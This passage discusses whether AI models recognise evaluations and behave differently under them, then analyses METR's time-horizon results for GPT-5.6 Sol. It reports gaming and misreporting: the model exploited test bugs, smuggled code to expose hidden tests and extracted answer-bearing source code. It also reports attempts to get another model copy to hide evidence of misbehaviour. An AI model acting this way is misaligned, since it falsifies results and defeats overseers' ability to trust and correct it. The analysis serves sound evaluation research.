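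Several studies have found that models can tell tests from ordinary use. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could distinguish records of the two better than chance, although the best did worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple statistical classifier to the internal activity of six models. At the best layer of each model, the classifier ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70 per cent of the time. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it might be in a test.

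A model that recognises a test may not act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports experiments on 37 open models in which detection and changes in behaviour did not always occur together. A classifier may also pick up differences in style that don't affect the model's behaviour. These studies are a reason to test each model for the problem, but they don't establish that every good test result is misleading.

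If a model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested, the effect on its success rate is easy to calculate. Suppose it behaves properly 99 per cent of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 90 per cent of the time otherwise. It recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of ordinary use for a test. Its measured rate is then 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 90, or about 97 per cent, but its rate in use is only about 90 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but no closer to the rate in use. If an earlier version recognised only 60 per cent of tests and was otherwise identical, its measured rate would have been about 95 per cent, so the newer model would seem to behave better when it had only become better at recognising tests.

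This is the generality problem again for a reliabilist, because "this model's behaviour" covers two types with different success rates, and a test measures mainly one of them. As a precaution in their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model show more signs of noticing the audit. But they looked for these signs in what the models wrote, and a model can register a difference internally without mentioning it.

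Checking a random sample of finished work avoids this problem in an ordinary research pipeline, because there is no separate test for the system to recognise. This is of limited use for a dangerous system, because people want to know how it will behave before they use it.

### METR's three time horizons

Even when researchers know what a model did in a test, they may disagree about what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks, records how long each would take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon.

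GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case the model smuggled code into its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

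| How METR treats cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not regard any of the three measurements as robust. The last is also far outside the range of the tasks. The longest tasks take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

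The success rate from one set of runs can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly, 20 fail honestly and 30 reach the required score by cheating. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 71 per cent if the cheating runs are left out. Only the first rate is relevant to someone deciding whether to believe the next result, since a faked solution is a false output however well it scores. The third rate measures how often the model succeeds when it doesn't cheat, and a user can't tell in advance when that will be. In METR's case, leaving out the cheating runs also removed all the data from several of the long tasks that were most informative.

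The strict rate also has a weakness, because it depends on evaluators catching the cheating. If the evaluators in the example noticed only 20 of the 30 cheating runs, they would report 60 per cent instead of 50. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats. A laboratory that changes the instructions or the way it detects cheating therefore can't assume that the measured rate still applies.

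OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions. METR found it reassuring that the model's cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and shared other incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if later models show far fewer such faults, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating is good news only if evaluators have an independent way of knowing how much they miss.
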